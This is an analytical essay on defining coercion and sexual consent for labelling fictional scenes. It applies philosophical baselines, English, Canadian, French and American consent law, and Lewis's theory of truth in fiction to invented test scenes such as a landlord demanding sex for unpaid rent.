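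On a moralised baseline, whether the very rich man is threatening the dying child's mother or making her an offer depends on whether he owes her the money for treatment. If a man on a lakeside tells a drowning swimmer that he will rescue him only for $10,000, most people think he ought to do it for nothing, so they regard his proposal as a threat to withhold something he owes the swimmer. If the rich man has the same duty towards the child, he is threatening the mother too. If paying for treatment would be generous but not required, he is making an offer, however disgusting it is. To settle the case with a moralised baseline, we must therefore first decide how much the rich owe strangers, which is at least as controversial as the original question.

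Feinberg thinks the offer is coercive, because the woman has no acceptable choice but to take it, but he also thinks it increases her freedom on balance. He holds that her consent is valid as the millionaire's defence against a charge of rape, but not as grounds for suing her if she breaks the agreement. The handout calls his verdict on the criminal charge dated, and many readers will agree. Even so, his distinction creates a problem for labelling, because a platform can't infer "non-consensual" from "coerced" if "coerced" has Feinberg's meaning.

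### THE RENT and THE SIGNATURE

In THE RENT, a landlord tells a tenant who is behind on rent that he will evict her unless she sleeps with him. Most readers will find this coercive, but that answer is surprisingly hard to get from a baseline.

Suppose we judge the landlord's proposal by what would probably have happened otherwise. If he had been tolerating the arrears and thought of eviction only as a way to get sex, refusing makes the tenant worse off, so he is threatening her. If he had already decided to evict her, refusing leaves her where she would have been, so he is making an offer. The scene doesn't show which is true. The answer also depends on what we remove from the situation when we imagine the alternative. If we replace the landlord himself, the new one might have evicted her as a matter of routine. The same difficulty arises in a nearly identical case from Daniel Lyons, discussed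 by Feinberg, in which a banker offers not to foreclose on a woman's mortgage if she sleeps with him.

A moralised baseline doesn't obviously help. The landlord has a legal right to evict her. If he also has a moral right, eviction would not leave her worse off than she ought to be, so his proposal would be an offer.

If he had told her he would evict her unless she painted the stairwell, that would sound like a reasonable arrangement, maybe even a kind one. Her arrears and his right to evict her would be the same, and only the demand would differ. So the fault in THE RENT seems to be that he uses eviction to get sex. Kiener reports that some defenders of moralised accounts accept that a proposal can be wrongful because it ties a permissible act to an improper demand, as in blackmail, where reporting a crime would be fine but using the report to extract something is not. Scott Anderson, in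 *Sex under pressure*, similarly argues that pressuring someone into sex differs in significant ways from pressuring them into an expensive purchase.

One could still call this a baseline by saying that the tenant is owed a decision about her home that doesn't depend on sex. That is plausible, but we reached it by first judging the demand improper. The second part of Wertheimer's account then raises the factual question of whether she could have borrowed the money or stayed with her sister, which the scene doesn't show either.

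THE SIGNATURE is difficult for another reason. If the brother mentions the last person who refused because he means to have the man beaten too, the baselines agree. People don't normally get beaten for keeping their farms, and they shouldn't be. The proposal is wrongful, and a serious beating leaves no reasonable alternative to signing, unless the police could protect him. (The law has its own tests for such signatures, under the headings of duress and undue influence.)

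The brother may not have made a threat at all. He may be frightened himself and passing on a warning about somebody else who wants the land. The man may also have missed the hint and signed out of affection. An annotator needs to work out what the characters meant and understood, which takes skill in reading but no theory of rights.

### Proposals that mix threat and offer

Suppose Owen had told Ruth that he would make her job permanent if she came upstairs and would let her contract lapse if she didn't. If the contract was due to be renewed, accepting would leave her better off than the baseline and refusing would leave her worse off. Hillel Steiner coined the word *throffer* for proposals like this.

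The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes throffers as threats because the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than the baseline. This seems right for labelling, because Owen's promise of a permanent job doesn't remove the penalty Ruth faces for refusing. But labellers still need to know the baseline, because if Ruth's contract was going to lapse anyway, Owen has made only an offer.

Harry Frankfurt's example of a mixed proposal is a judge who tells a convicted thief to pay fifty dollars or go to prison for ten years. *Coercion* (2026), a handout on Frankfurt, explains that the judge is threatening prison but also offering a bargain, because fifty dollars is far less than he could fairly demand.

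In *Coercive Offers*, Robert Stevens points out that three claims can't all be true: that coercion requires a threat, that some offers are coercive, and that no proposal is both a threat and an offer. Stevens rejects the first. A labelling guide that lets annotators tick both "threat" and "offer" avoids this choice unless a single label is needed.

### Does the label require a moral judgment?

These cases suggest an argument about classifiers:

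1. Whether a proposal coerces depends on its baseline.
2. The right baseline depends on what people are owed.
3. So labelling a scene "coerced" requires a moral judgment.
4. Word patterns alone cannot supply that judgment.

The first premise is too simple, because changing the demand in THE RENT changed the verdict. Several philosophers would reject one of the first two premises altogether.

Zimmerman keeps baselines but denies that they depend on what people are owed. Socialists and defenders of the free market have long argued about whether low wages coerce workers, and both sides think they are arguing about freedom. If coercion were by definition a violation of rights, they would have to settle who has which rights before they could say whether anyone was coerced, and the question of coercion would then no longer matter. Zimmerman also thinks a definition based on rights gives the wrong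 explanation of why coercion is bad. In his view, it is bad because it frustrates people's desires or treats them as mere means, whether or not it breaks an earlier obligation.

Zimmerman therefore always uses a morally neutral baseline and accepts that the slave owner is making an offer. The offer is coercive because the slave would strongly prefer to start from freedom, a feasible alternative that the owner actively prevents him from reaching. Zimmerman illustrates the last condition with two factory owners on an island. A kidnaps a man, leaves him on the beach and offers him a terrible job. B, who had no part in the kidnapping, makes the same offer before A does. Zimmerman thinks both exploit the man but only A coerces him. On this account, the lecherous millionaire exploits the mother without coercing her, though he would probably be coercing her if he had secretly bought up the only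 supply of the drug.

This is a serious alternative, but it has a difficulty. In one case, P steals a car that Q needs to earn a living and offers to return it if Q does an unpleasant job. In the other, Q had stolen the car from P, who takes it back and makes the same offer. The only important difference is that P had a right to take the car in the second case. If rights are irrelevant, the two cases should be judged alike, but Zimmerman admits that he isn't sure about the second. The same difficulty arises in THE RENT, where the landlord would be taking back a flat he owns.

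**Frankfurt** is harder to classify. Zimmerman reads him as moralising coercion, while Anderson lists him among those who avoid doing so. Each seems to be right about a different part of his view. Frankfurt's account of threats is partly moral, because withholding a benefit can be a threat when the recipient needs it, can't readily get it elsewhere and has to pay an unfair price. But his strict sense of coercion adds a psychological condition, that the threat must arouse a desire the victim can't resist and doesn't want to act on.

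A guide based on Frankfurt's strict sense of coercion would ask whether the character could have resisted, and it would produce odd labels. Frankfurt thinks that someone who calmly hands over a wallet because it is sensible acts under duress but is not coerced. The tenant who weighs her options and decides that she can't face eviction would not be coerced either. Few other philosophers think coercion requires the victim's will to collapse.

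Anderson thinks that discussions of coercion have focused too much on the victim. Accounts that define coercion by how the victim's situation changes typically need a baseline to measure the change from, as he explains in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*. In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (2010), he starts instead from what the coercer can do. He treats coercion as the use of a power to stop another person from acting in a wide range of ways, typically through violence, imprisonment or threats of either. For example, a large man and a small woman can deal with each other as equals in nearly every respect as long as he gives her good reason to think that he won't use his strength against her. Once he shows that he is willing to use it, his strength can affect all their later dealings.

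This fits THE SIGNATURE well. Anderson would say that the brother, even if he is bluffing, borrows power from people who have carried out similar threats. It works less well for THE RENT. Anderson counts economic threats as coercive when the person making them can cut someone off from a crucial good such as housing, which usually requires something close to a monopoly. The only landlord in a remote town may have that power, but one of several hundred in a city probably doesn't. Anderson also excludes cases in which the weaker party is to blame for being in the other's power, so it might matter whether the tenant fell behind because she was ill or because she gambled. It would be strange if gambling made the landlord's proposal less coercive, and deciding who is to blame looks like a moral judgment. Anderson allows that such judgments sometimes help establish who has power over whom, and denies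 only that they are part of what coercion is.

So premises 1 and 2 are both disputable, and one can define coercion without mentioning what people are owed. But the resulting label may not settle whether consent is valid. Kiener notes that on non-moralised accounts, a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces the suspect just as a robber coerces a victim. Defenders of these accounts often admit that they need a further value judgment to say when coercion invalidates consent. A platform that wants to separate consensual scenes from coerced ones has to make that judgment too. The conclusion in line 3 therefore still holds if "coerced" means pressured in a way that invalidates consent, but it needs a different argument.

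Line 4 needs more care. The words of a proposal don't determine whether it is coercive, as "your money or your life" shows, but a program may still be able to give the right label. Policy writers can make the moral judgment in advance, for example by stating that any demand for sex backed by eviction counts as coercion. A program can also imitate the judgments of the people who labelled its training examples. And when a robber points a gun, both baselines give the same answer, so nobody has to choose between them. Somebody still has to make the moral judgment, though, and counting threatening words can't replace it in a disputed case.

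### Pressure without a proposal

In the original scene, Owen doesn't propose anything, so Nozick's second and third conditions seem to fail, unless the drinks and the upcoming decision about Ruth's contract together amount to a hint. Anderson's account may suit the scene better, since he thinks officials who use their powers for personal ends may be coercing people. But Ruth's fear could come entirely from her own mind, and Owen may not intend to let the evening affect her contract.

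Fear of a partner's anger raises a similar problem. Suppose a woman agrees to sex because she remembers what her husband did the last time she said no. He may have put his fist through a door, or he may have sulked for days. Either way, he says nothing tonight. The broken door can reasonably count as a standing threat, because he has shown what he is willing to do. Sulking alone would probably not qualify, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes mere disapproval and emotional manipulation from its topic by stipulation. Many marriages fall between these two cases, with one person finding it easier not to refuse. An annotator who sees only tonight's scene can't tell any of these marriages apart.

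When poverty pressures someone into consenting, there may be nobody to accuse of coercion. Almost all theorists assume that coercion requires a person or a group, and Feinberg treats poverty and illness as background to someone's consent unless the other party wrongfully caused them. Frankfurt, though, compares two travellers who avoid the left-hand path at a fork, one because a man on the hillside will start an avalanche if he takes it, and the other because the snow will fall by itself. He sees no reason to call either traveller less free than the other. Zimmerman could accept this and still say that only the first traveller faces a coercer. Zimmerman's distinction is the useful one for labelling whether one character coerces another, but a reader who cares mainly about whether the tenant was free may think that it misses the point.

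Social arrangements are harder to treat as background, because people maintain them. In 1848, John Stuart Mill wrote that laws that assigned a wife's earnings to her husband and compelled her to live with him gave "some ground for regarding every act done by her as done under coercion". If so, a classifier would have to flag nearly every marriage in a Victorian novel, happy or not.

Catharine MacKinnon, a feminist legal scholar, argues more broadly that a "yes" is good evidence of freedom only if the person could have said "no" without suffering much for it. Where men as a group have more power than women, she argues, many women can't, and asking whether a particular woman agreed treats the two people as equals when they are not. MacKinnon wrote in 1987, "Politically, I call it rape whenever a woman has sex and feels violated," a line Janet Halley quotes at the head of *The Move to Affirmative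 Consent*. McJunkin (2024) similarly argues that criminal law focuses so much on the moment of consent that it overlooks how social inequality constrained the choice.

The usual reply is that if inequality between men and women were enough to invalidate a woman's agreement, no woman in an unequal society could validly consent to sex with a man, however much she wanted to. That is hard to believe, and rather insulting to those women. It would also make the label useless for sorting fiction, since it would apply both to rape scenes and to sex scenes between contented couples.

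MacKinnon's defenders can answer that her line is a political claim about whose experience should count, and that it depends on the woman feeling violated, which most women in happy relationships don't. This helps, but it makes the label depend on a feeling that may come later, so Ruth's scene would have no label until the next morning's chapter. Lisa Schwartzman, in *Defining Rape* (2019), agrees that social power matters but objects to MacKinnon's focusing only on force. Schwartzman would examine both force and non-consent in light of social inequality.

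A narrower argument seems more promising. It holds that inequality makes coercion possible, and that a character coerces another when he uses that inequality to get compliance. According to Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, Anderson's *Conceptualizing Rape as Coerced Sex* (2015) develops a similar view, in which coercion is again the use of unequal power to restrict what someone can do. This view allows for valid consent between unequal people. But it makes the judgment depend heavily on whether Owen is using his power over Ruth or merely has it, and the scene doesn't settle that.

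### What an annotator would need to know

Each of the following facts matters to at least one theory of coercion, but no theory needs all of them. The last column is a rough guide to ordinary scenes, and a talkative narrator can change any entry in it.

| What the annotator needs | Why it matters | Does the scene usually state it? |
|---|---|---|
| What one character demands | The same penalty may be acceptable for one demand and not for another | Usually, though Owen demands nothing aloud |
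| What will happen after a refusal | There may be a threat, an offer or both | Often, but sometimes only as a hint |
| Whether the other character understands and believes it | Without this, Nozick finds no coercion | Sometimes, if the narrator reports thoughts |
| Why the other character complies | Pity or desire may explain it instead | Sometimes |
| Who has power over whom | Anderson's account depends on it | Often, through jobs and relationships, but perhaps in an earlier chapter |
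| What would have happened without the proposal | This sets the predictive baseline | Rarely |
| Who caused the weaker character's predicament | Zimmerman's account depends on it | Rarely within the scene itself |
| What other options the character had | This bears on whether there was a reasonable alternative | Rarely |
| What the character is owed | This sets the moralised baseline | Almost never |

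A longer excerpt may supply most of these. The landlord's diary could reveal that he never meant to evict anyone, and an earlier chapter could mention the tenant's sister and her spare room. What the tenant is owed is different, because an annotator can reject a character's or narrator's opinion about it without misreading the book. (Whether an author can settle the matter by writing it into the story is a separate problem.) Two annotators who agree on every other row can still disagree about whether a landlord with a right to evict may offer to waive it for sex, and reading further won't resolve their disagreement.

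## Legal tests of consent read as labelling rules

Legislatures have already written rules about consent for strangers to apply. Jurors would probably disagree about THE RENT as much as annotators do, but a trial has to end in a verdict, and a statute specifies what the verdict depends on. A platform could copy a statute's definitions into its labelling guide or prompt instead of writing its own. It would borrow only the definitions, since these statutes govern acts between real people and other laws govern depictions.

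### England and Wales: choice, freedom and capacity

Under section 74 of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, "a person consents if he agrees by choice ...". The Act doesn't define choice, freedom or capacity. Sections 75 and 76 help a little by adding presumptions, which are conclusions that a court must draw once the prosecution has proved certain facts.

The presumptions in section 76 are conclusive, so no other evidence can rebut them. There was no consent if the defendant intentionally deceived the complainant about the nature or purpose of the act, or obtained the complainant's agreement by impersonating someone the complainant knew personally.

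Those in section 75 are weaker. They cover six circumstances:

- Someone was using violence against the complainant or making them fear immediate violence.
- Someone was making the complainant fear such violence against another person.
- The complainant was a prisoner, unlawfully, and the defendant was not.
- The complainant was asleep or unconscious.
- A physical disability prevented the complainant from communicating whether they consented.
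- Someone had given the complainant, without their consent, a substance capable of stupefying or overpowering them.

If the defendant knew of the circumstance, the court presumes there was no consent. If there is enough evidence to make consent a real issue, the presumption lapses and the jury decides under section 74.

Neither list mentions eviction, dismissal or blackmail, and the word "immediate" excludes a threat to beat someone up next week. All of these have to come under "freedom". The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Rape and Sexual Offences*, recommends checking first for capacity and then for whether the complainant could choose freely and "was not constrained in any way". Taken literally, that test would invalidate almost all consent. The guidance also rightly distinguishes consent from mere submission, but an annotator who can't tell whether the tenant was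 free won't find it easier to tell whether she submitted. According to The Student Lawyer's *The Sexual Offences Act 2003 the issue of consent*, the legal scholars Ashworth and Temkin think the definition relies on concepts too philosophically complex for criminal justice.

The courts have been more specific about lies. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's summary of *R v Lawrance* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that a lie can invalidate consent if it is closely connected to the physical performance of the act. A lie about wearing a condom can therefore invalidate consent, but a lie about being infertile can't. This may not be the morally important line, since a woman who doesn't want to become pregnant might care equally about both lies, but annotators could apply it consistently.

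### Canada: consent in the mind and consent as communicated

Section 273.1 of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985) defines consent as "voluntary agreement" to the sexual activity in question, and the agreement must be present while the activity takes place. A list then sets out when there is no consent:

- Somebody else expresses the agreement on the complainant's behalf.
- The complainant is unconscious, or incapable of consenting for another reason.
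- The accused induces the complainant to take part by abusing a position of trust, power or authority.
- The complainant expresses, by words or conduct, a lack of agreement to begin or to continue.

The list is not exhaustive. Section 265(3), which applies to all assaults, adds submission because of force, threats or fear of force, fraud, or the exercise of authority.

Vandervort's *Sexual Consent as Voluntary Agreement* proposes applying Canadian law as a series of mandatory questions, because police, prosecutors and judges otherwise tend to rely on their own beliefs about normal sexual behaviour. This approach amounts to prescriptive labelling, and it looks much more like an annotation guide than section 74 does.

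The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Ewanchuk* (1999). A man interviewed a job applicant in his van and then took her into his trailer, closing the door in a way that made her think he had locked it. He made a series of sexual advances. Each time she said no, he stopped, but soon went further. She was frightened throughout but tried to look relaxed because she thought that showing fear might make him violent. The trial judge believed her but acquitted the man, ruling that her behaviour amounted to "implied consent".

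The Supreme Court convicted him. It held that Canadian law has no defence of implied consent to sexual assault, and it gave "consent" two meanings for two stages of the case. To decide whether the complainant consented, the court considers only her state of mind at the time. To decide whether the accused had a guilty mind, it asks whether he believed that she had *communicated* agreement by words or conduct, so a belief that she secretly wanted him to touch her is no defence.

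So the Court uses the mental account for one purpose and something close to Dougherty's account for another. I think this is better than using either account for both, but it means that anyone who copies "the Canadian definition" into a prompt needs to say which stage it comes from. Vandervort, for example, describes Canadian consent as the communication of voluntary agreement, which fits the second stage better than the first.

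The judgment describes consent at the first stage as the complainant having "wanted" the touching in her mind. An annotator who followed this literally would label a scene non-consensual if a wife was willing but not in the mood, which the Court didn't intend. When it turns to fear, the Court explains that the issue is whether the complainant believed she had to comply or be harmed, not whether she would have preferred to do something else.

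That fear need not be reasonable, and she need not have shown it, but it must be fear of force. If Ruth kisses Owen because she fears for her contract, the rule about fear doesn't apply. The rule about abuse of power applies only if Owen induced the kiss by abusing his position.

### Rules based on force, and the French reform

Older definitions often left consent out and listed what the offender had to do. Until November 2025, the French penal code defined sexual assault as a sexual violation committed with "violence, contrainte, menace ou surprise" (violence, constraint, threat or surprise). Surprise includes some kinds of deception. According to a bill in the Assemblée nationale, showing that a complainant had not consented was not enough to establish the offence, because the prosecution also had to prove one of the four means.

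The reform's final text, the Sénat's *Proposition de loi modifiant la définition pénale du viol* (2025), instead defines sexual assault as any non-consensual sexual act. Consent must be free and informed, specific, given beforehand and revocable. Courts assess it in light of the circumstances and can't infer it from silence or lack of reaction alone. An act committed by any of the four old means counts as non-consensual. The text became law no. 2025-1057 of 6 November 2025, according to AP-HP's *Loi n° 2025-1057 du 6 novembre 2025* (2025), a notice from the Paris public hospitals.

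The sentence about silence would matter in THE NARRATOR, where an employee is silent all evening and her boss reports that she plainly wanted him. If her silence is his only evidence, the French rule doesn't allow an annotator to infer consent from it. The American Law Institute's *Updated "Consent" Definition* (2016) is more permissive because it allows people to infer consent from "both action and inaction" in the context of all the circumstances, so her silence could count as some evidence that she was willing.

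The American Law Institute is a private body of lawyers that drafts model laws for American states to adopt, and the states vary a great deal. Its later *Model Penal Code* (2022) still contains a separate offence based on physical force. The offence applies when someone uses or threatens physical force or restraint, openly or by implication, and this causes the other person to submit. The Institute doesn't offer this as a complete account of consent, and the code has other offences for other cases. Taken alone, though, it is a good example of a force-only labelling rule, and I use it as one below.

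### Signatures, and patterns over time

None of these definitions was written for THE SIGNATURE. English contract law deals with such cases mainly through duress and undue influence.

*Duress* requires illegitimate pressure that leads someone to make the contract. Threats of violence are the clearest example. In *Barton v Armstrong*, a New South Wales case which the Privy Council decided in the 1970s, a businessman signed a deed after another threatened to have him killed, though he also had commercial reasons to sign. The judges held that the threats needed to be only *a* reason for signing, and that the man who made them had to prove that they had contributed nothing. Courts are stricter about causation when the pressure is economic, and they also consider whether the victim had a reasonable alternative, much as Wertheimer does. A threat to do something lawful can also be duress, but the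 UK Supreme Court made clear in *Pakistan International Airlines v Times Travel* (2021) that this is rare.

*Undue influence* doesn't require a threat. If one person places trust and confidence in another and then enters into a transaction that calls for explanation, a court may infer that the trusted person abused that trust unless there is evidence to the contrary. The House of Lords set this out in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001). The law assumes influence in some relationships, such as solicitor and client, but not between brothers.

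In both cases the contract is usually *voidable*, meaning that it stands until the victim has it set aside. Someone who signs under duress can keep the contract if they later decide they are content with it, so contract law has a status between valid and void.

The English offence of controlling or coercive behaviour, in the Serious Crime Act 2015, covers repeated or continuous behaviour towards a partner, former partner or relative. It applies only if the offender knows or ought to know that the behaviour will have a serious effect. An effect is serious if the victim fears violence on at least two occasions, or suffers serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupts daily life.

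This helps with the husband who once put his fist through a door. A novel could show over ten chapters that he is guilty of the offence, even if no chapter contains a threat. But his guilt doesn't establish whether his wife consented on any given night, so the offence would work better as a label for the relationship, with the scenes labelled separately.

### The English Act as a procedure

Sections 74 to 76 translate fairly easily into steps for an annotator:

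1. Does the other character deceive this one about the nature or purpose of the act, or impersonate someone they know? If so, label the scene non-consensual and stop.
2. Does one of the six circumstances in section 75 apply, and does the other character know it? If so, label the scene non-consensual, unless the text contains real evidence of consent. If it does, go on.
3. Does the character have the capacity to choose? If not, label it non-consensual.
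4. Is the character free to choose? If not, label it non-consensual.
5. Does the character agree by choice? If so, label it consensual. If not, label it non-consensual.

**THE RENT.** The landlord deceives nobody and threatens no violence, and nothing suggests that the tenant lacks capacity, so the first three steps are quick and the label depends on step 4. Annotators who think that the threat of losing one's home takes away one's freedom will label the scene non-consensual, while those who think that a miserable choice is still a free one will go on to step 5 and label it consensual. Most would probably label it non-consensual, and so would I, but the wording of the Act doesn't show that the others have misread it. The statute therefore leaves open the question about threats and baselines that we hoped it would settle.

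**THE GAME.** Here the procedure does better. Section 74 concerns whether the wife agrees, and English law doesn't require a complainant to communicate a lack of consent. Her "no" is therefore only evidence of whether she agrees, and the earlier chapter explains it away. If nothing suggests that she has changed her mind, the label is consensual. If the game involves violence, step 2 produces a provisional label of non-consensual, but the earlier chapter is just the sort of evidence that sends the annotator on to the later steps. (English law does set a limit. Nobody can consent to actual bodily harm or worse for sexual gratification, apart from some risks of infection.)

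**THE SIGNATURE.** Strictly, the procedure gives no label, because section 74 defines consent only for sexual offences. Applying the procedure by analogy doesn't help much. Step 2 doesn't cover the brother's remark, because any violence the remark hints at isn't immediate, and step 4 is as vague as before.

The duress test gives a clearer answer. If the brother meant the remark as a threat and fear was one of the man's reasons for signing, the signature is voidable, even if he also signed out of affection. If the brother meant no threat, an annotator should consider undue influence. Giving away a farm calls for explanation, so the label depends on whether the man habitually trusted his brother with such decisions, which the rest of the book may show.

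### The same scenes under Canadian law

In THE RENT, the Canadian list gives the annotator something definite to apply. The landlord uses his power over the tenant's home to get sex, which looks like inducing her by abusing a position of power, so the label is non-consensual. "Abusing" is still a moral term, but it concerns what the landlord does with his power, which seemed to be what was wrong with his proposal. The annotator doesn't have to decide whether he had a right to evict her.

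The label for THE GAME changes in the opposite direction. There is no consent if the complainant "expresses, by words or conduct, a lack of agreement", and the wife says "no", so a literal reading makes the scene non-consensual. I think the better reading is still that her "no" isn't a refusal, but the rule doesn't mention private codes, and a labelling guide that adopted it would need to.

The contrast is sharper when someone gives permission before falling asleep. The Public Defender Service, which defends people in criminal cases in England and Wales, gives a hypothetical case in which Ben tells Alice that he would love to wake up to find her touching him sexually. The next morning she does it, and he is pleased. After they split up, he reports her to the police. Under the English Act, the court starts by presuming that Ben didn't consent, because he was asleep and Alice knew it, but his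 request is evidence against the presumption. In Canada his request doesn't help her, because the Supreme Court held in *R. v. J.A.* (2011) that consent must be active throughout every phase of the activity, and an unconscious person can't give such consent, even if they gave permission in advance.

Section 273.1 doesn't apply to THE SIGNATURE any more than the English Act does, so again we can use it only by analogy. The nearest Canadian rule concerns fear of force. Unlike duress, which starts from what the brother did, this rule starts from what the man believed. If the man mistook the brother's innocent remark for a threat, he would have no claim of duress, but by analogy with *Ewanchuk* his fear would still mean that he didn't consent. Mixed motives may also matter. The Court's plainest statement about fear covers a complainant who agrees *solely* because of it, whereas in *Barton* it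 was enough for fear to be one of several reasons.

| Scene | English procedure | Canadian rules | Force-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| THE RENT | Depends on "freedom"; probably non-consensual | Non-consensual, through abuse of power | Not flagged |
| THE GAME | Consensual, given the earlier agreement | Non-consensual if her "no" counts as a refusal | Flagged only if he uses or threatens force |
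| THE SIGNATURE | Not covered; voidable if there was duress or undue influence | Not covered; by analogy, no consent if he signs from fear of force | Not covered; by analogy, flagged if the remark is a threat |
| Ben, asleep | Presumed non-consensual, but his request may rebut this | Non-consensual | Not flagged |

A classifier that scored perfectly on labels from one column would make mistakes on labels from another, without having misread a word.

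The American model code has more exact rules for two of these scenes. Its offence of sexual assault by extortion covers a threat of any action that would make "someone of ordinary resolution" in the same situation submit. The threatened action needn't be unlawful, so the landlord's legal right to evict makes no difference. The test is whether an ordinary person with the tenant's savings and options would have given in. This is close to the second part of Wertheimer's test but differs from the Canadian rule on fear, under which even an unreasonable fear counts.

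For THE GAME, the code has a defence of *explicit prior permission*. The person must have given permission orally or in writing, and it must specify three things: that the partner may ignore expressions of unwillingness, what kinds of force or threat are allowed and how far they may go, and which words or gestures will withdraw the permission. The partner can't rely on this permission while the other person is asleep. An annotator can check the earlier chapter for these requirements. As far as we know, the couple's agreement meets only the first. If they never settled on a safe word, the permission isn't explicit and the husband would lose the defence, though most readers of a novel would hardly notice the omission.

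The American Law Institute's *Sexual Assault and Related Offenses* records that the Institute's members approved this draft in 2022, subject to amendments. In *Article 213 of the American Law Institute’s Model Penal Code*, Murphy, who helped to write the draft, describes the new defence as one of its innovations. The draft is therefore better evidence of how carefully lawyers can specify a rule than of what the law is anywhere.

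### Which elements a text can supply

An annotator could find some elements of the legal tests in the passage being labelled and others elsewhere in the book, but some aren't in the book at all.

| Element | Where to look | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, or an open threat of it | The passage | A hint can pass for a friendly remark |
| A spoken refusal | The passage | An earlier agreement may have changed its meaning |
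| Sleep or unconsciousness | The passage | The character may be pretending |
| Impersonation | The whole book | The reader may learn of it chapters later |
| Prior permission and its limits | The whole book | The characters may have agreed on it before the story begins |
| Trust, dependence or power | The whole book | A job title shows power but not its abuse |
| Repeated controlling behaviour | The whole book | One scene shows one instance at most |
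| Capacity | The passage for the facts, judgment for the threshold | Two annotators may count the same drinks and disagree |
| "Freedom", "abusing", "illegitimate", "reasonable", "ordinary resolution" | The annotator's own judgment | More text may not settle the disagreement |

The force-only rule uses mostly elements from the top of the table, so annotators would probably agree well. A classifier trained on their labels would probably score well too, but it would miss THE RENT every time. Section 74 can cover any kind of pressure, but only because whoever applies it must decide what "freedom" means in the hard cases. A platform that chooses a rule for its agreement score may therefore choose one that misses most of the coercion it wanted to find.

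The Canadian list is a reasonable compromise. It names abuse of power, so annotators at least know to look for it, and further guidance can explain what counts. Canadian law encourages such guidance by treating whether a listed situation rules out consent as a question of law. Appeal courts can therefore correct a trial judge's understanding of the rule, much as whoever writes a labelling guide can correct an annotator's. Whether readers change their verdicts when given a legal definition is a separate question for experiments.

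### What a court has and an annotator lacks

Courts rely on witnesses as well as statutes, and in *Ewanchuk* the applicant's testimony was decisive. She had tried to seem at ease, so a record of what she did, without what she thought, might well have looked ambiguous. The trial judge knew she had been afraid because she said so under oath and he believed her. Ruth is fictional, so if the author doesn't report her thoughts, no testimony can supply them.

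Courts sometimes decide whether there was consent without the complainant's account of their state of mind. In a later decision, the Supreme Court of Canada considered complainants who can't give one because of memory loss, drugs or illness. A court can still order tests, call a barman or play hotel security video, but an annotator has only the book.

Courts also use a burden of proof to decide cases when they are unsure. Suppose a careful reader finishes THE SIGNATURE and thinks it 70 per cent likely that the man signed out of fear. That would establish the point in a civil claim, where the standard is more likely than not, but not in a criminal trial, where the prosecution must exclude reasonable doubt. Criminal courts demand more because a wrongful conviction is so serious, which is no reason to label a scene "consensual" when it is 70 per cent likely not to be. A platform has to set its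 own threshold according to what the label will do to the text. It can also add an "unclear" label, whereas the Canadian Supreme Court allows no third option between consent and its absence.

A conviction depends on more than whether the complainant consented, so a model that labels consent shouldn't be asked whether a character would be convicted. In England and Wales, a defendant is guilty of rape only if the complainant didn't consent *and* the defendant didn't reasonably believe that they did. The court takes into account any steps the defendant took to find out. Canada also limits the defence of honest belief. The Department of Justice Canada's *A Definition of Consent to Sexual Activity* explains that the defence is unavailable to someone who failed to take reasonable steps to find out. In a case like that of the frightened woman who pretends to welcome a man, a model could correctly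 predict a "not guilty" verdict and so mislabel the scene as consensual.

This also makes court outcomes poor training data. According to the French bill, only 0.6 per cent of rapes and attempted rapes led to a conviction in 2020. Among rapes with a recorded police complaint, only 14.7 per cent led to a sentence that year. Labelling the remaining cases as consensual sex would train a classifier to treat unreported crimes, abandoned investigations and failures of proof as examples of consent.

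Finally, a criminal court decides whether a particular defendant is guilty of a particular offence, and the name of the offence can depend on facts unrelated to consent. *Introduction* (Franklin, Piercy and colleagues, 2024), the opening chapter of a book on consent, discusses an episode from Thomas Malory's *Le Morte Darthur*. Launcelot drinks a cup of wine that leaves him badly intoxicated, and he sleeps with a woman he takes for his lover. He says afterwards that he acted against his will. If the woman was knowingly impersonating his lover, the first step of the English procedure is enough to label the scene non-consensual, without assessing his freedom or how drunk he was. Yet the offence would not be rape, because English law limits rape to penetration with a penis. Franklin and colleagues point out that in medieval England he would have had no legal term for what happened to him.

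## What counts as true in a story

An annotator deciding whether Ruth consented has to work out what happened in the story from the text alone. Some things are true in a story although the author never wrote them down, such as the fact that Ruth has parents. A text can also contain things that aren't true in the story. Maier and Semeijn, in *Extracting fictional truth from unreliable sources*, give an example from *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, in which Huck complains that the widow Douglas grumbles over the food before anybody may eat, and readers realise that she is saying grace.

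Maier and Semeijn call the principle that any statement in a work of fiction is true in the world of that work *Authorial Authority*. *Huckleberry Finn* has a counterexample, in which Huck says the widow grumbles over her supper when she is actually saying grace. A classifier that relies only on a scene's wording makes the same mistake as Huck, and also misses whatever the author left out.

### How readers fill the gaps

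Most later work on this problem starts from the philosopher David Lewis's *Truth in fiction* (1978). Lewis thinks a storyteller normally pretends to report known facts. To find out what is true in a story, he therefore considers the possible worlds (complete ways things might have been) where someone really is reporting known facts in the story's words. A claim is true in the story if, among these worlds, one where the claim holds is more like our world than any where it doesn't.

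Sherlock Holmes therefore has a liver, though Conan Doyle never mentions it, because a world in which he lacks one differs from ours more than the stories require. But it isn't true in the stories that his liver is average in size, or that it's larger, or that it's smaller, because equally close worlds differ on this.

The story may leave Ruth's reason for sitting down again undetermined, just as the Holmes stories leave the size of his liver undetermined. In some of the closest worlds she is thinking of her contract, and in others she has changed her mind. It is then true in the story that she has some reason, but not that she has any particular one. A real woman in that bar would have had a particular reason even if nobody discovered it. So "unclear" can be the correct label for a fictional scene, and adding more annotators won't produce a better one.

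Comparing the story with the real world sometimes gives the wrong result. In "The Speckled Band", Holmes deduces that a snake killed someone by climbing down a bell-rope. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fiction, the species Conan Doyle probably had in mind can't climb ropes, which would make it true in the story that Holmes bungled the case. Lewis's other version of the analysis avoids this by starting from beliefs that were *overt* in the author's community, meaning that nearly everyone held them and thought that nearly everyone else did too. But this version also makes it true in many old novels that women are markedly inferior to men.

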